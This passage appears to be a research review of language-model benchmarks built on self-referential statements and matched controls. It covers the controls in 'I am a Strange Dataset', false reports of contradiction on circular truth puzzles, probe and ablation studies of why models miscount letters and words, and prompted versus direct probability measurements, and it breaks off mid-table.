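The first possibility fits the numbers well. The open models averaged about 54% for generation on the full set of originals, so a difference of −3.7 points would put them at about 50% on the controls, the expected score if nothing in the text before the ending helps a model choose. The negative differences would then mean only that the originals can be solved from the text provided and the controls can't.

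It is unclear which method the testers used. The README in Thrush and colleagues' code repository has instructions for rerunning the evaluations on the main dataset, but it doesn't cover the controls. The repository also includes the evaluation script and the saved outputs for the models in the paper, which should be enough to determine the method. Until someone does that, the generation differences are not evidence about self-reference in either direction.

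### What else changes between the two versions

Thrush and colleagues call their controls "minimally different", which is accurate for the wording. Some of the remaining differences could hide a model's problem with self-reference, and others could make a model seem to have a problem when it doesn't.

The most visible difference between a statement and its control is length. The doubled-word statement has 26 words, and its control has 54. The control also contains a second sentence that the solver might examine by mistake. For example, "The number of words in the following sentence is nine" itself has ten words, so a solver who counts the words in it instead of the sentence below will reject a true statement. These extra demands make the control harder and lower the control difference. A model with a self-reference problem could then score equally on both versions, while a model without one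 could show a negative difference.

A more basic flaw is that the control still contains self-reference, because the lower sentence keeps the words "this sentence" from the original. A solver can ignore their meaning and treat the sentence as a string of words to count or search, as the researchers intended. But a model could also skip the claim above it and judge the lower sentence alone. It would then be solving the original problem, and because the claim and the lower sentence have the same truth value, it would get the control right whenever it could solve the original.

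The effect on the control difference is easy to calculate. If a model judges the lower sentence alone on a share s of the controls, it must handle the self-reference on those after all, and the difference shrinks from 0.5m(1 − r) to:

control difference = 0.5m(1 − r)(1 − s)

The model in the earlier example, with m = 0.8 and r = 0.5, scores 90% on the controls and 70% on the originals. If it judges only the lower sentence on half of the controls, its control score drops to 80%, the difference shrinks from 20 points to 10, and the formulas give r = 0.67. If it does so on every control, the difference is zero and the formulas give r = 1, although the model still mishandles half of the self-referential items it could otherwise solve. A lower sentence that made no claim about itself would remove this problem.

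In some pairs, the duplication instead makes the control easier. In the food-word control, both the claim and the lower sentence mention guava, cake and carrot. A solver that searches the wrong sentence still reaches the right verdict, and one that overlooks "carrot" in one sentence can still find it in the other. Another item arranges its words in the shape of the letter "p", and both sentences in its control have that shape, so looking at either is enough. This redundancy raises the control score, and therefore the difference, for reasons that have little to do with understanding "this sentence".

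The instructions also differ. The model must judge whether "a self-referential statement" is true or false in the originals, and whether "a statement about a sentence" is true or false in the controls. The word "self-referential" might help the model by indicating that the statement refers to itself, which would lower the difference. It might also lead the model to expect a trick or a paradox, which would lower the score on the originals and raise the difference. The control instruction is ambiguous because both sentences in the control are statements about a sentence and the prompt doesn't specify which one to judge.

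With few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts, the worked examples differ too. Both sets have three pairs of examples and share the pair in the shape of a letter. The originals' other two pairs are a question about the number of words in the last line and the sentence with its words in reverse order. The controls use the word-count and food-word items instead. These are plainer and probably more like the items that a model then has to judge, which would make the controls easier and increase the difference.

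Most of these objections can't explain GPT-4's one clear result, a difference of +12.11 on zero-shot validation. Length and leftover self-reference would both make a positive difference smaller, and that prompt contained no worked examples. The redundancy in some controls and the change of instructions could still explain it. A tester could easily check the effect of the instructions by running both versions again with a neutral prompt that asks only whether the first sentence is true. A difference close to zero is much harder to interpret, because it could mean that self-reference doesn't lower a model's performance, or that the longer control and the leftover "this sentence" offset the drop.

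### No human scores on the controls

The Mechanical Turk workers scored 89.25% on validation, but they judged only the self-referential statements, not the controls. Human scores on both versions would show how much the rewording matters for solvers who have the prerequisite skills.

If the workers had scored 80% on the controls, that would suggest that the second sentence and the extra length lowered people's scores by about 9 points. A difference of zero in a model would then start to look like a self-reference problem concealed by a harder control. If the workers had scored 99%, people would also find the self-referential version about 10 points harder. GPT-4's 12-point difference would then be close to the human one and would not indicate a weakness peculiar to language models.

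## Circular truth statements: is self-reference the cause of false paradoxes?

A solver can check "This sentence has five words" by counting. Counting can't settle "This sentence is true", because its truth depends only on itself. The items in *I am a Strange Dataset* don't depend on circular truth, but the best-known paradoxes do. For example, the liar sentence, "This sentence is false", is false if it is true and true if it is false.

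Circular statements aren't always paradoxical. For *Phantom Paradoxes*, Ji Ho Bae gave language models circular problems with exactly one solution, and the models often answered that there was none. Bae calls these false reports of contradiction phantom paradoxes, and used several kinds of control to test whether self-reference causes them.

### A circle with one solution

Suppose three speakers make these statements:

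- A: "B is true."
- B: "C is false."
- C: "A is false and B is true."

Here "B is true" means that B's statement is true. A solution labels each statement true or false so that every label agrees with what the statement claims.

There are eight ways to label the three statements true or false. A's statement requires A and B to have the same label, and B's requires B and C to have opposite labels. Only two labelings meet both conditions, one with A and B true and C false, and the other with A and B false and C true. The second fails because C's statement can't be true while B is false. So A and B are true, C is false, and there is no paradox.

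A solver who follows the references one by one never reaches the solution, because A depends on B, B depends on C, and C depends on A and B. Guessing and correcting can also fail. If the solver starts with all three false and updates them simultaneously, the first update makes only B true, the second makes all three true, the third leaves only A true, and the fourth returns to only B, so the same three states repeat forever. To find the solution, the solver has to consider all three statements together.

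Bae removes the circle by replacing some references with the values they have in the solution. In this example, "A is false" is false and "B is true" is true, so C's statement becomes "FALSE and TRUE". C is now false regardless of A and B, so B is true, and therefore A is true. The solution hasn't changed, but a solver can now reach it in three steps.

### Groundedness

In 1975 the philosopher Saul Kripke described a procedure that makes this difference precise. It starts with every statement's value unknown and evaluates the statements in rounds. An "and" statement becomes false as soon as one part is false, and an "or" statement becomes true as soon as one part is true, even if the other part is still unknown. In a finite set of statements like these, a statement is grounded if it eventually receives a value, and ungrounded if it stays unknown.

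Groundedness is a separate matter from how many solutions there are:

| Statements | Solutions | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|
| "This sentence is false" | None | No |
| "This sentence is true" | Two | No |
| A, B and C above | One | No |
| A, B and C, with C changed to "FALSE and TRUE" | One | Yes |
| "This sentence contains four words" | One | Yes |

The last example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses it to show that self-reference isn't enough for a paradox. The sentence has five words, so it is simply false.

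Sentences that refer to each other in a circle can still be grounded. If A is the sentence "B is true or two plus two is four" and B is the sentence "A is true", A becomes true in the first round and B in the second. Self-reference, circularity and groundedness can therefore vary separately, and an experiment could in principle test which of them leads models to report contradictions.

### Why existing puzzles could not answer the question

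Researchers had already tested models on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver works out who is which from what they say about one another. Every speaker makes a claim about some speaker, so following the references eventually leads back to a speaker already visited. Every puzzle therefore contains a circle, which leaves no circle-free puzzles for comparison.

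Philipp Mondorf and Barbara Plank's *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire* (2024) sorted models' mistakes on such puzzles into categories, such as misunderstanding what truth-tellers and liars do or misquoting a statement. It had no non-circular versions of the puzzles, so it could not attribute any category of mistake to circularity. Some versions of the task also cannot reveal the error that interested Bae, which is wrongly judging a puzzle contradictory. In the version used by *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026), the model must assign a type to each of two people, so it cannot report a contradiction.

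Another puzzle, Web of Lies, gives the solver a starting truth value. An example from *LiveBench* (2024) is "Ka says Yoland tells the truth. Yoland lies. Does Ka tell the truth?" The starting value makes the question grounded, and models were getting nearly all such questions right by October 2022. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) added circles, such as two people who each say that the other tells the truth. The correct answer for both is "unknown", so a model that gave this answer for everyone in such a circle would be right without any reasoning.

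### Three controls

Bae built 144 families of problems. Each family presents one logical structure in several versions, with four to six named items. The analysis focuses on 56 core families in which the circular problem has exactly one solution and its grounded version has the same solution.

Each prompt asks about one item and allows four answers. TRUE and FALSE mean the item has that value in every solution, UNDERDETERMINED means its value differs between solutions, and INCONSISTENT means there is no solution. In the core families, INCONSISTENT is always wrong.

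The three controls remove different things:

- **Grounded twins** remove the circle. As in the example above, constants replace the references that close it, and the rest of the wording stays the same.
- **Constraint twins** remove the talk of truth. They restate the problem as a list of conditions, such as "At least one of (bit B equals 0), (bit C equals 0) holds." The solutions stay the same, and the solver still has to search for them.
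- **Perplexity-matched controls** are meant to rule out unfamiliar wording as the cause. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. Bae wrote 13 grounded versions of each problem with different item names, some of them random strings of letters. For each model, a program then looked for a version about as predictable as the circular problem.

Bae also worded the circular problems and their grounded twins a second way, using registers that are on or off instead of utterances that are true or false.

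### How often models reported a contradiction

The models were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.2-11B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-VL-8B, all open-weight. On average, they wrongly answered INCONSISTENT on circular problems 31.0 percentage points more often than on grounded twins, 36.4 points more often than on constraint twins and 37.1 points more often than on perplexity-matched controls.

The next table shows how often each model answered INCONSISTENT, combining the two wordings.

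| Model | Circular | Grounded twin | Constraint twin | Circular minus grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.6% | 4.5% | 3.6% | +57.1 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 55.4% | 43.8% | 23.2% | +11.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.8% | 8.0% | 3.6% | +43.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12.5% | 0.9% | 5.4% | +11.6 |
| Average | 45.3% | 14.3% | 8.9% | +31.0 |

Qwen and Llama-3.2-11B have the same gap of 11.6 points for opposite reasons. Qwen answered most problems correctly and rarely reported a contradiction in either version. Llama reported contradictions in nearly half of the grounded twins as well, so its rate had less room to rise. Llama's gap is the only one of the four that isn't statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.9 to 24.1 points.

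The average gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Bae calculated one difference for each family, averaged over models and wordings, then randomly flipped the signs of the 56 differences 100,000 times. If the circle made no difference, flipped results as large as the real one would be common, but they almost never occurred. The idea came from a pilot with only four families, in which 10 of 16 responses to two circular problems with unique solutions were INCONSISTENT, compared with 3 of 16 for their grounded versions. Bae fixed the main tests before collecting any responses to the 144 new families.

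Counting only INCONSISTENT answers may understate Qwen's trouble with circles, because a circle can also keep a model from answering at all. Qwen gave no usable answer to 18 of its 112 circular prompts, compared with 1 of 112 grounded ones. It tends to reason at length, and some of its responses reached the 4,096-token limit. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) shows a more extreme case: a reasoning model working on a truth-teller puzzle with twelve people kept repeating a sentence that ended with "I'm at a loss."

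### What the types of error add

Judged by accuracy alone, the controls point in opposite directions. Models answered 32% of circular problems correctly, 72% of grounded twins and 18% of constraint twins. The control difference is therefore about +40 points for the grounded twins and −14 for the constraint twins. The types of error are more informative:

| Answer | Circular | Grounded twin | Constraint twin |
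|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 32% | 72% | 18% |
| INCONSISTENT | 45% | 14% | 9% |
| Another wrong answer, or none usable | 23% | 13% | 73% |

The comparison with grounded twins does not isolate the effect of self-reference. Replacing references with constants removes the circle, but it also makes the problem much easier, because the solver no longer has to search for a solution. Perhaps the models output INCONSISTENT whenever a problem was too hard for them, and the circular problems were harder.

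Bae answers this objection with the constraint twins. They were even harder, yet models answered INCONSISTENT only 9% of the time. When models got them wrong, they most often answered UNDERDETERMINED. Difficulty alone evidently doesn't make these models report a contradiction in every kind of problem. This would not have shown up if the test had recorded only whether each answer was right.

### A rival explanation for the constraint twins

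The models may have reported few false contradictions in the constraint twins because they rarely report contradictions in lists of constraints, even real ones. In 36 other families, the circular problem has no solution and INCONSISTENT is correct. The models gave that answer 64% of the time for the circular versions but only 16% for the constraint versions. Bae also included ordinary constraint problems that didn't involve truth or circularity. For those with no solution, the models answered INCONSISTENT in 3 of 32 responses, all from Qwen.

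*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) reports the same habit. The researchers gave 12 models more than 2,700 logical formulas and asked whether each had a solution. The models tended to say yes every time, which can produce high accuracy if most of the formulas do have solutions. The researchers therefore paired nearly identical formulas, only one of which had a solution, and gave credit only if a model judged both correctly. Under this scoring, the models could get at most 16% on Bae's constraint problems, because they recognised only 16% of the unsolvable ones.

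Accuracy on constraint twins was 18%, which is also below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The models were mostly not solving these problems, and may have given whatever answer the format suggested. They often answered INCONSISTENT for statements about one another and UNDERDETERMINED for a list of conditions. This difference between the formats is still interesting, but it doesn't show that removing the talk of truth helped the models recognise that a solution existed.

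The second wording, about on/off registers, gives another reason to doubt that talk of truth causes the error. Its problems contain no utterances that call each other true or false, but the gap between circular problems and their grounded twins was 32.1 points, slightly larger than the 29.9 points for the truth wording. In the circular problems of both wordings, each item gets its value from other items in a circle. Since a register isn't a sentence, this result is also some of the study's best evidence that sentence self-reference isn't necessary for the error.

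Bae recommends restating circular rules as constraints and passing them to a separate solver program. The separate program matters because the models themselves were less accurate on the constraint versions and missed most of the real contradictions.

### The perplexity control was nearly always the grounded twin

The 37.1-point gap for perplexity-matched controls mostly repeats the first comparison, so it is not a third, independent confirmation. The matching program could choose any of the 13 grounded versions, including the grounded twin itself, which uses the usual letters. In the core families, it chose the twin in 159 of 171 matches across the four models. In the other 12, no model answered INCONSISTENT to either the control or the twin.

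The gap is probably larger than 31.0 mainly because the average leaves out most of the results for Qwen, which has one of the two smallest gaps. The program found a match for Qwen in only 12 of the 56 core families, compared with 52 for Gemma, 51 for Llama-3.2-11B and all 56 for Llama-3.3-70B.

There is better evidence against unfamiliar wording as the cause. For every model, each circular problem was more predictable per token than its grounded twin, perhaps because the grounded twins use unusual phrases such as "the constant TRUE". If unpredictable text caused the false contradictions, the grounded twins should have produced more of them.

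Predictable text can still describe an unfamiliar task. Models have probably read many discussions of the liar paradox and few circular problems with a unique solution, so they may have learned to associate statements about one another's truth with paradox. Matching perplexity wouldn't remove that association. Bae similarly suggests that models treat a circle they can't settle as a sign of contradiction, which is correct for the liar but wrong for every circular problem with a solution.

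### Keeping self-reference and changing groundedness

In the core families, every circular problem is ungrounded and every twin is grounded, so the main comparison can't separate circularity from ungroundedness. Grounded circles, like the one with "two plus two is four", would help separate them.

Bae used a smaller set of 64 natural-language items, in 16 groups that differ in wording. Each group contains a liar, a truth-teller (such as "This sentence is true"), a grounded self-referential statement, and an ungrounded one with the same answer as the grounded one. Comparing the last two varies groundedness while holding self-reference constant. The ungrounded statements received the answer INCONSISTENT 23.4 points more often than the grounded ones, with a confidence interval from 12.5 to 32.8.

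This gap was 37.5 points for statements whose correct answer is FALSE and 9.4 points for those whose correct answer is TRUE. Each ungrounded false item opens with "Both are the case" and then makes two claims about itself, that it is true and that it is false. The correct answer is FALSE because the two claims can't both hold, and if the sentence is false, at least one of them fails, which is consistent. INCONSISTENT answers may be a response to the contradiction between the two claims rather than to whether the problem has a solution.

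Each model judged eight false items of each kind, so the gap of 37.5 points is 12 extra INCONSISTENT answers out of 32. Eight came from Qwen, which judged every liar, truth-teller and grounded item correctly but called all eight of the "Both are the case" sentences inconsistent. On the true items, the whole gap comes from three extra answers by Llama-3.2-11B.

Models also reported false contradictions in the grounded false items. Gemma called all eight inconsistent, Llama-3.3-70B six and Llama-3.2-11B five, for a total of 19 false contradictions in 32 answers. Kripke's procedure settles these statements in its first round. Groundedness clearly helped Qwen but not Gemma.

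These results don't show how much self-reference contributes, because all 64 items refer to themselves. A useful addition would be "Both are the case: the door is open; the door is not open," an ordinary false statement with no self-reference or circularity. If models also labeled it INCONSISTENT, they would probably be confusing a contradictory sentence with a problem that has no solution.

### Looking for the answer inside the models

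Bae also checked whether the models' internal activity contained the correct answer before they began to write. Bae first compared each model's activity on 64 true and 64 false arithmetic statements, such as "the sum of 35 and 34 equals 70", to find a direction that separates the true statements from the false ones. Bae then measured where the model's activity fell along that direction at the end of each test question.

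Given one question whose answer was TRUE and one whose answer was FALSE, this measurement ranked them correctly 69% to 85% of the time for grounded twins in the truth wording, depending on the model. It did so 44% to 51% of the time for circular problems, which is about as good as guessing, and 52% to 60% of the time for constraint twins. Bae concludes that an unsettled value isn't enough to produce a false contradiction, since the constraint twins had one too, and that it must be combined with a circle of truth statements.

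This conclusion has the same problem as the constraint twins, whose low rate of INCONSISTENT answers may be a habit. A later breakdown also weakens the link between the internal signal and groundedness. In 27 "one-step" families, the signal towards the correct answer was clearly stronger for the grounded twin than for the circular problem, by 0.61 standard deviations. In the 29 families where the value has to propagate through other items, the difference was only 0.03, with an interval that includes zero. The measurement may therefore detect whether the twin states the answer almost directly, rather than whether a chain of references can be settled.

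### Four small models and no replication yet

The individual answers were fairly unstable, but their average is much more reliable. The models originally processed prompts in batches, which slightly changes the rounding in their calculations. When Bae reran 256 prompts one at a time, 81 final answers changed. The changes went both ways, though, and the gap between circular problems and grounded twins in those families was 30.5 points, compared with 27.3 before.

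None of the four models is a frontier system, and the most accurate of them, Qwen, had one of the two smallest gaps. A problem with six items has only 64 possible labelings, and a stronger model could check them all. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 did well on small formulas, so it might solve most of Bae's problems, leaving too few errors to show whether it shares the habit. A tester would need larger problems, which would probably produce more errors, since models up to GPT-5 still had great difficulty with many formulas of more than 25 variables.

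Bae ran the study in October 2026, and no one appears to have published a reply or replication yet. The planned release of the prompts, outputs and recorded internal activity would let other researchers test newer models and add the missing controls.

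## Miscounted letters and words: finding the step that fails

Counting is probably the prerequisite skill that self-referential items most often require, and models scored close to chance on the numerical and sub-word items of *I am a Strange Dataset*. A matched control can show that a model also miscounts when there is no self-reference, but not why, because counting takes several steps. The model has to identify the letters or words, keep track of how many there are, and output the total. Several recent studies have tried to find out which step fails.

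### Tokenization as the usual explanation

A program called a tokenizer divides text into tokens and gives the language model an identifying number for each, so the model doesn't receive the text letter by letter. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often in a large sample of text. Common words and parts of words end up as single tokens.

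If a tokenizer divides "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", the model receives two numbers, neither of which shows the letters. To count the r's, the model must have learned from its training text that "straw" contains one and "berry" two. Models became well known for answering that "strawberry" has two r's, and the usual explanation is tokenization. Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2025) also attribute such failures to tokenization in *The Strawberry Problem*. They found on 19 artificial tasks that models do learn about the letters inside tokens, but suddenly and late in training.

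If this explanation is right, errors should depend on how the tokenizer divided the text.

### Two tests with different answers

*CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) tested this on strings of 4 to 10 characters from ordinary text. Two of its tasks ask how often a letter occurs in a string and how many different letters the string has. The other two ask for the position of a letter's first or last occurrence. Seven models, including GPT-4o, had to reply with only a number. On average they got 77% right when counting one letter, 48% when counting different letters, 44% for first positions and 32% for last positions.

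The researchers then calculated how strongly correct answers correlated with properties of the string. For GPT-4o's counts of one letter, the correlation was −0.34 with the true count, −0.10 with the length of the string and 0.01 with its number of tokens. GPT-4o thus made more mistakes when the letter occurred more often, while the number of tokens made almost no difference. On both position tasks, GPT-4o's accuracy correlated most strongly with the length of the token containing the letter, and it fell as that token got longer. In most of the weaker models, other properties correlated more strongly with accuracy.

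These correlations leave most errors unexplained. A correlation of −0.34 accounts for about 12% of the variation in whether an answer is right. The link with the true count may also reflect a general tendency to give low answers, which Uzan and Pinter observed. A letter that occurs in a short word usually occurs only once, so a model that always answered "1" would often be right and would fail whenever the true count was higher. This may be why Mistral-7B, the weakest model overall, scored 72% on counting one letter but only 16% to 31% on the other tasks.

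Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, reached the opposite conclusion about counting. They generated random strings from two letters, such as a and b, and asked models to count how often one of the letters appeared. Each string was presented in four formats, from an unbroken string to one that gave every letter its own token. This works like a matched pair because the letters and the correct answer stay the same while the tokens change. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini counted the a's correctly.

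| String length | Prompt | Unbroken string | One token per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | Answer only | 30.1% | 50.7% |
| 10–20 | Step by step | 45.7% | 96.8% |
| 20–30 | Answer only | 15.1% | 15.8% |
| 20–30 | Step by step | 9.1% | 81.6% |
| 30–40 | Answer only | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| 30–40 | Step by step | 2.0% | 56.1% |

For strings of more than 20 letters, tokenization made a large difference only when the model worked step by step. Without written steps, it failed in either format, presumably because the count itself was too hard. With written steps, it could go through the letters one at a time if each was a separate token, but not if several were merged into one. The largest gap, for counting b's, was about 81 points.

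The two studies are therefore compatible. Uzan and Pinter used short strings and allowed no written steps, so their models had little opportunity to go through the letters one by one. They also compared strings that differed naturally, while Zhang, Cao and colleagues changed the format of the same string, which gives better evidence about causes. But besides changing the tokens, the separators make the prompt longer and make the string resemble a list.

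### Longer words and smaller tokens

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models without separators, using English words and random strings of the same lengths. Tokenizers have fewer ready-made tokens for random strings, so each token covered 1.9 letters on average, compared with 3.2 for English. The random strings should be easier if large tokens hide letters, and harder if unfamiliar text is the problem.

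The random strings were significantly easier in 23 of 197 comparisons across tasks, models and prompts, and harder in two. Most comparisons showed no clear difference, so tokenization seems to matter in some cases but not most.

The study's most striking result is weaker evidence because it doesn't separate the effect of token count from that of word length. When models had to give the length of an English word without reasoning first, accuracy fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. But words with more tokens are usually longer, and longer words are harder to count anyway. The same problem affects the finding that random strings were easier than English words with the same number of tokens, because those strings are usually shorter.

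Another way to test the explanation is to give the model the information that tokenization hides. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) describes models with spelling information added to each token's internal representation. This improved counting, and the largest model with the added information counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly, while the one without it output "2". But the models still couldn't spell words backwards, and would output "wheat" instead of "taehw". Having information about a word's letters evidently isn't enough for every task that uses them.

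### Information that doesn't reach the output

A model may miscount because it lacks the information it needs, or because it has the information but fails to output it. Researchers can't tell which from the answer alone, so they have looked inside the models.

A model processes text in a series of layers. Each token has an internal state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to these states to predict something, such as the correct count. If the probe also predicts the count on prompts it wasn't fitted on, the states contain information about the count.

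*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) used probes to study letter counting in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so a model that always answered "1" would score 33%. The models scored close to that, and the Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1". But probes could read information about the correct count from the early and middle layers, and a few components in the last layers lowered the probability of the correct answer.

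The researchers located these components by copying internal states from one prompt's run into another's, using only prompts where the model already leaned towards the correct count. That part of the evidence therefore doesn't directly show what happens when the model is wrong.

### Counting apples

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) had models count whole words, each exactly one token, so the task didn't involve letters hidden inside tokens. One prompt asked how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. A second replaced one "apple" with "banana", and a third asked how many words were in a list of ten different words. The table shows the answers for space-separated lists.

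| Model | Ten apples | Nine apples and a banana | Ten different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Two of the models could count ten different words but not ten occurrences of "apple". The two prompts aren't perfectly matched, because one involves counting how often a given word appears and the other involves counting all the words. Each result also comes from a single prompt, which produced the same answer in all ten runs.

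Venkatesh then looked for the count inside the models, using 13 lists of 3 to 15 repeated words. For each list, a probe fitted to the other 12 predicted the number of words. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probe's predictions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in word count at every layer after the initial input, including the layer where the wrong answer took over.

To find that layer, Venkatesh converted the state at each stage into the number the model would give if it answered at that point. For ten apples, the number was 12 going into layer 14 of 16. It was still 12 after the layer's attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, but changed to 8 after the layer's MLP, which processes each token's state separately.

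Venkatesh describes this as a late block overwriting a correct count. That fits Llama-3.2-3B well. With ten apples, the model favoured 10 going into the MLP of layer 26, and the block changed it to 14. In the smaller Llama, the block replaced one wrong number with another. A probe could read the correct count, but the model already favoured 12 before the block, as it did for every list of 8 to 15 apples.

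Venkatesh next ran an ablation, which means disabling a component to see what changes. Setting the block's output to zero in Llama-3.2-1B left the answer for ten apples at 8. It changed the answer for lists of 12 and 15 apples from 8 to 16, and it never corrected a wrong answer. In Llama-3.2-3B, Venkatesh also replaced the block's output with its average for lists of different words. The model then answered correctly for 8, 9 and 11 apples and was off by one for 10, 12 and 15.

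### What the probe and the ablation show

Ablating the block changes the answer, which is evidence that the block helps cause the error. In the smaller Llama, the ablation is also evidence that the block isn't the only problem. If a correct count had been ready for output and only this block was suppressing it, removing the block should have produced the correct answer.

The probe is evidence that information about the count is present, but not that the model can use it. Prompt length could also be a simpler explanation for the probe's accuracy, because each extra apple adds one token. A probe that read only the length of the prompt would predict the count just as well.

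Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, separated count from length by placing the target among other items, so that lists of the same length could have different counts. In six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, probes could decode count and length independently, but the models' immediate answers were right only 10% to 48% of the time. In three of the six models, the probe recovered the exact count more often than the model output it. This is better evidence that a count can be present without reaching the answer, though only for half of the models tested.

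### List counting fails in several ways

Even if the count usually gets lost late in the model, the way it gets lost may differ between models. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 1,300 lists and asked how many items each list had. The lists had 3 to 15 items, with 20 lists for each combination of length and type of item, such as common words, rare words or random strings.

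The table shows four of the seven models. The last column covers only lists of common words that the model miscounted.

| Model | Correct, common words | Correct, random strings | Typical error | Probe recovers the true count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 92% | Nearby even number for an odd one | 85% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 38% | 46% | Nearby even number for an odd one | 90% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 30% | 45% | One of a few mid-sized numbers | 95% |
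| Llama-3.1-70B | 43% | 54% | Too low | 96% |

Qwen2.5-32B correctly counted all 20 lists of ten common words but only one of the 20 lists of eleven, for which it often answered "12". Neither a general loss of accuracy with length nor hidden letters would produce this pattern.

The random strings took about four times as many tokens per item, yet all seven models counted them more accurately, by 7 to 24 points. The extra tokens therefore didn't make these lists harder. The random strings differ more from one another than common words do, which may have helped the models tell them apart.

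A probe trained on shuffled answers would score about 7%. But list length and prompt length rise together here too, and the probe didn't learn a general measure of quantity. A probe fitted to lists of 3 to 10 items predicted about 10 for every longer list.

Qwen and Gemma made the same kind of error, so Ait Hou and colleagues tested whether the same repair would work for both. They reversed and halved the output of a late MLP. On lists with an odd number of items that the models had miscounted, this corrected 20% of Qwen2.5-32B's answers and 25% of Qwen2.5-14B's, but only 5.5% of Gemma's, so the same error can evidently have different internal causes. The change wasn't a real repair for Qwen either, because it broke 182 correct answers while fixing 84 wrong ones.

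Prompting the models to list the items before giving the number worked much better. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-2-27B then got 98% to 100% right, and OLMo-2-32B got at least 97%. These models can count up to 15 items, but they need to write out the steps to do it reliably.

### How far current models can count

Dai and Fan measured how far 205 models could count a sequence of identical items, such as repeated letter a's separated by commas, without tools. They lengthened the sequence one item at a time and found the point beyond which each model was wrong more often than right. The median was 50 items and the maximum was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317, Gemini 3.7 Flash 352 and GPT-5.6 Sol about 95. All three are 2026 models, and their makers have since released newer ones.

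Newer models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4 reached the maximum of 627, while the later Claude Opus 5 reached 179 or less. The separator also greatly affected how far some models could count. Claude Sonnet 5 could count to 89 with commas but only to 19 with section signs (§). Across 16 models and 11 formats, the number of tokens per item explained only about 1% of the variation within models.

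Reasoning didn't help the typical model either. For 77 models that can run with or without it, the median change was zero, even though reasoning used 224 times as much text in the median case. Models that first listed the items, however, had near-perfect scores. To explain the difference, Dai and Fan suggest that written steps help only when a model can tie each step to a particular place in the input. It can do that with a list of different words, but a note such as "40 so far" doesn't identify which of 300 identical a's it refers to.

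They also tested whether the last step, writing out the number, causes errors. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was often wrong by exactly 100. It often made the same error when it had to answer in words or in separate digits, so the format of the final answer wasn't the cause. But this model reasons before it answers, and it could have made the mistake there.

An ordinary sentence has far fewer than 50 words, so a current frontier model can probably count them. In the guessing model, m should therefore be high for such items, so a difference from the control could be detected. The results for identical items are weaker evidence about other kinds of counting. Counting the occurrences of "e" in a sentence is more like counting items in the mixed lists, where the six open-weight models often failed at counts they could manage when all the items were the same.

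### What failing both members of a pair can mean

If a model wrongly judges both "The number of words in this sentence is nine" and its control to be false, it probably failed at a step common to both, but the pair can't show which one. The model may have miscounted the words, or it may have counted correctly and then made a mistake comparing the result with "nine". It may also fail different control items for different reasons.

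Additional versions of the control can narrow down which step fails. If the model gives the right number when asked for a count but the wrong verdict when asked for "true" or "false", the problem is probably in the comparison or the verdict. If it succeeds only after listing the words, it can identify them but has trouble counting them without written steps. For letter counts, a version with separated letters would help test whether tokenization contributes to the error. These changes are easier to make to the control than to the self-referential item, because rewriting a sentence that describes itself can change whether the description is true.

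If a control replaces the counted sentence with a different one, the replacement should have exactly the same number of words. In the counting studies, Qwen2.5-32B scored 100% on lists of ten common words and 5% on lists of eleven. If a control had one word fewer than the original, a similar error could produce a difference of up to 95 points between the two, even if the model had no difficulty with self-reference.

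## Asking a model about its own knowledge of language

The question "Which sentence are you more likely to produce?" is a case of model self-reference, because it is about the model that answers it. The correct answer depends on what the model would write, so a tester can't find it by counting words and has to use the model's probabilities. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence. The tester can then check whether the sentence the model chose has the higher probability.

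### Direct and prompted measurements

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested whether asking a model questions is a good way to measure its grammar. One of their examples begins "The keys to the cabinet". In a direct measurement, the tester gives the model only these words and checks whether "are" is more probable than "is" as the next word. In a prompted measurement, the tester asks the model which word is most likely to come next, then compares the same two probabilities. The question adds task demands, so a model can pass the direct test and fail the prompted one. The direct measurement therefore serves as a control, since it uses the same sentence without the question.

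The researchers tested three Flan-T5 models and three from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The models had to predict the last word of 606 sentences and news excerpts, choose the more plausible ending in 395 pairs ("The archer released the arrow" or "interview"), and judge 735 pairs in which only one sentence was grammatical ("Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied"). They judged these last pairs both one sentence at a time and side by side.

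Each task had three prompts: a simple question, an instruction addressed to "a helpful writing assistant", and a more complex question that came after the sentence. The table shows how closely the prompted results correlated with the direct ones, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Task | Simple question | Instruction | Complex question |
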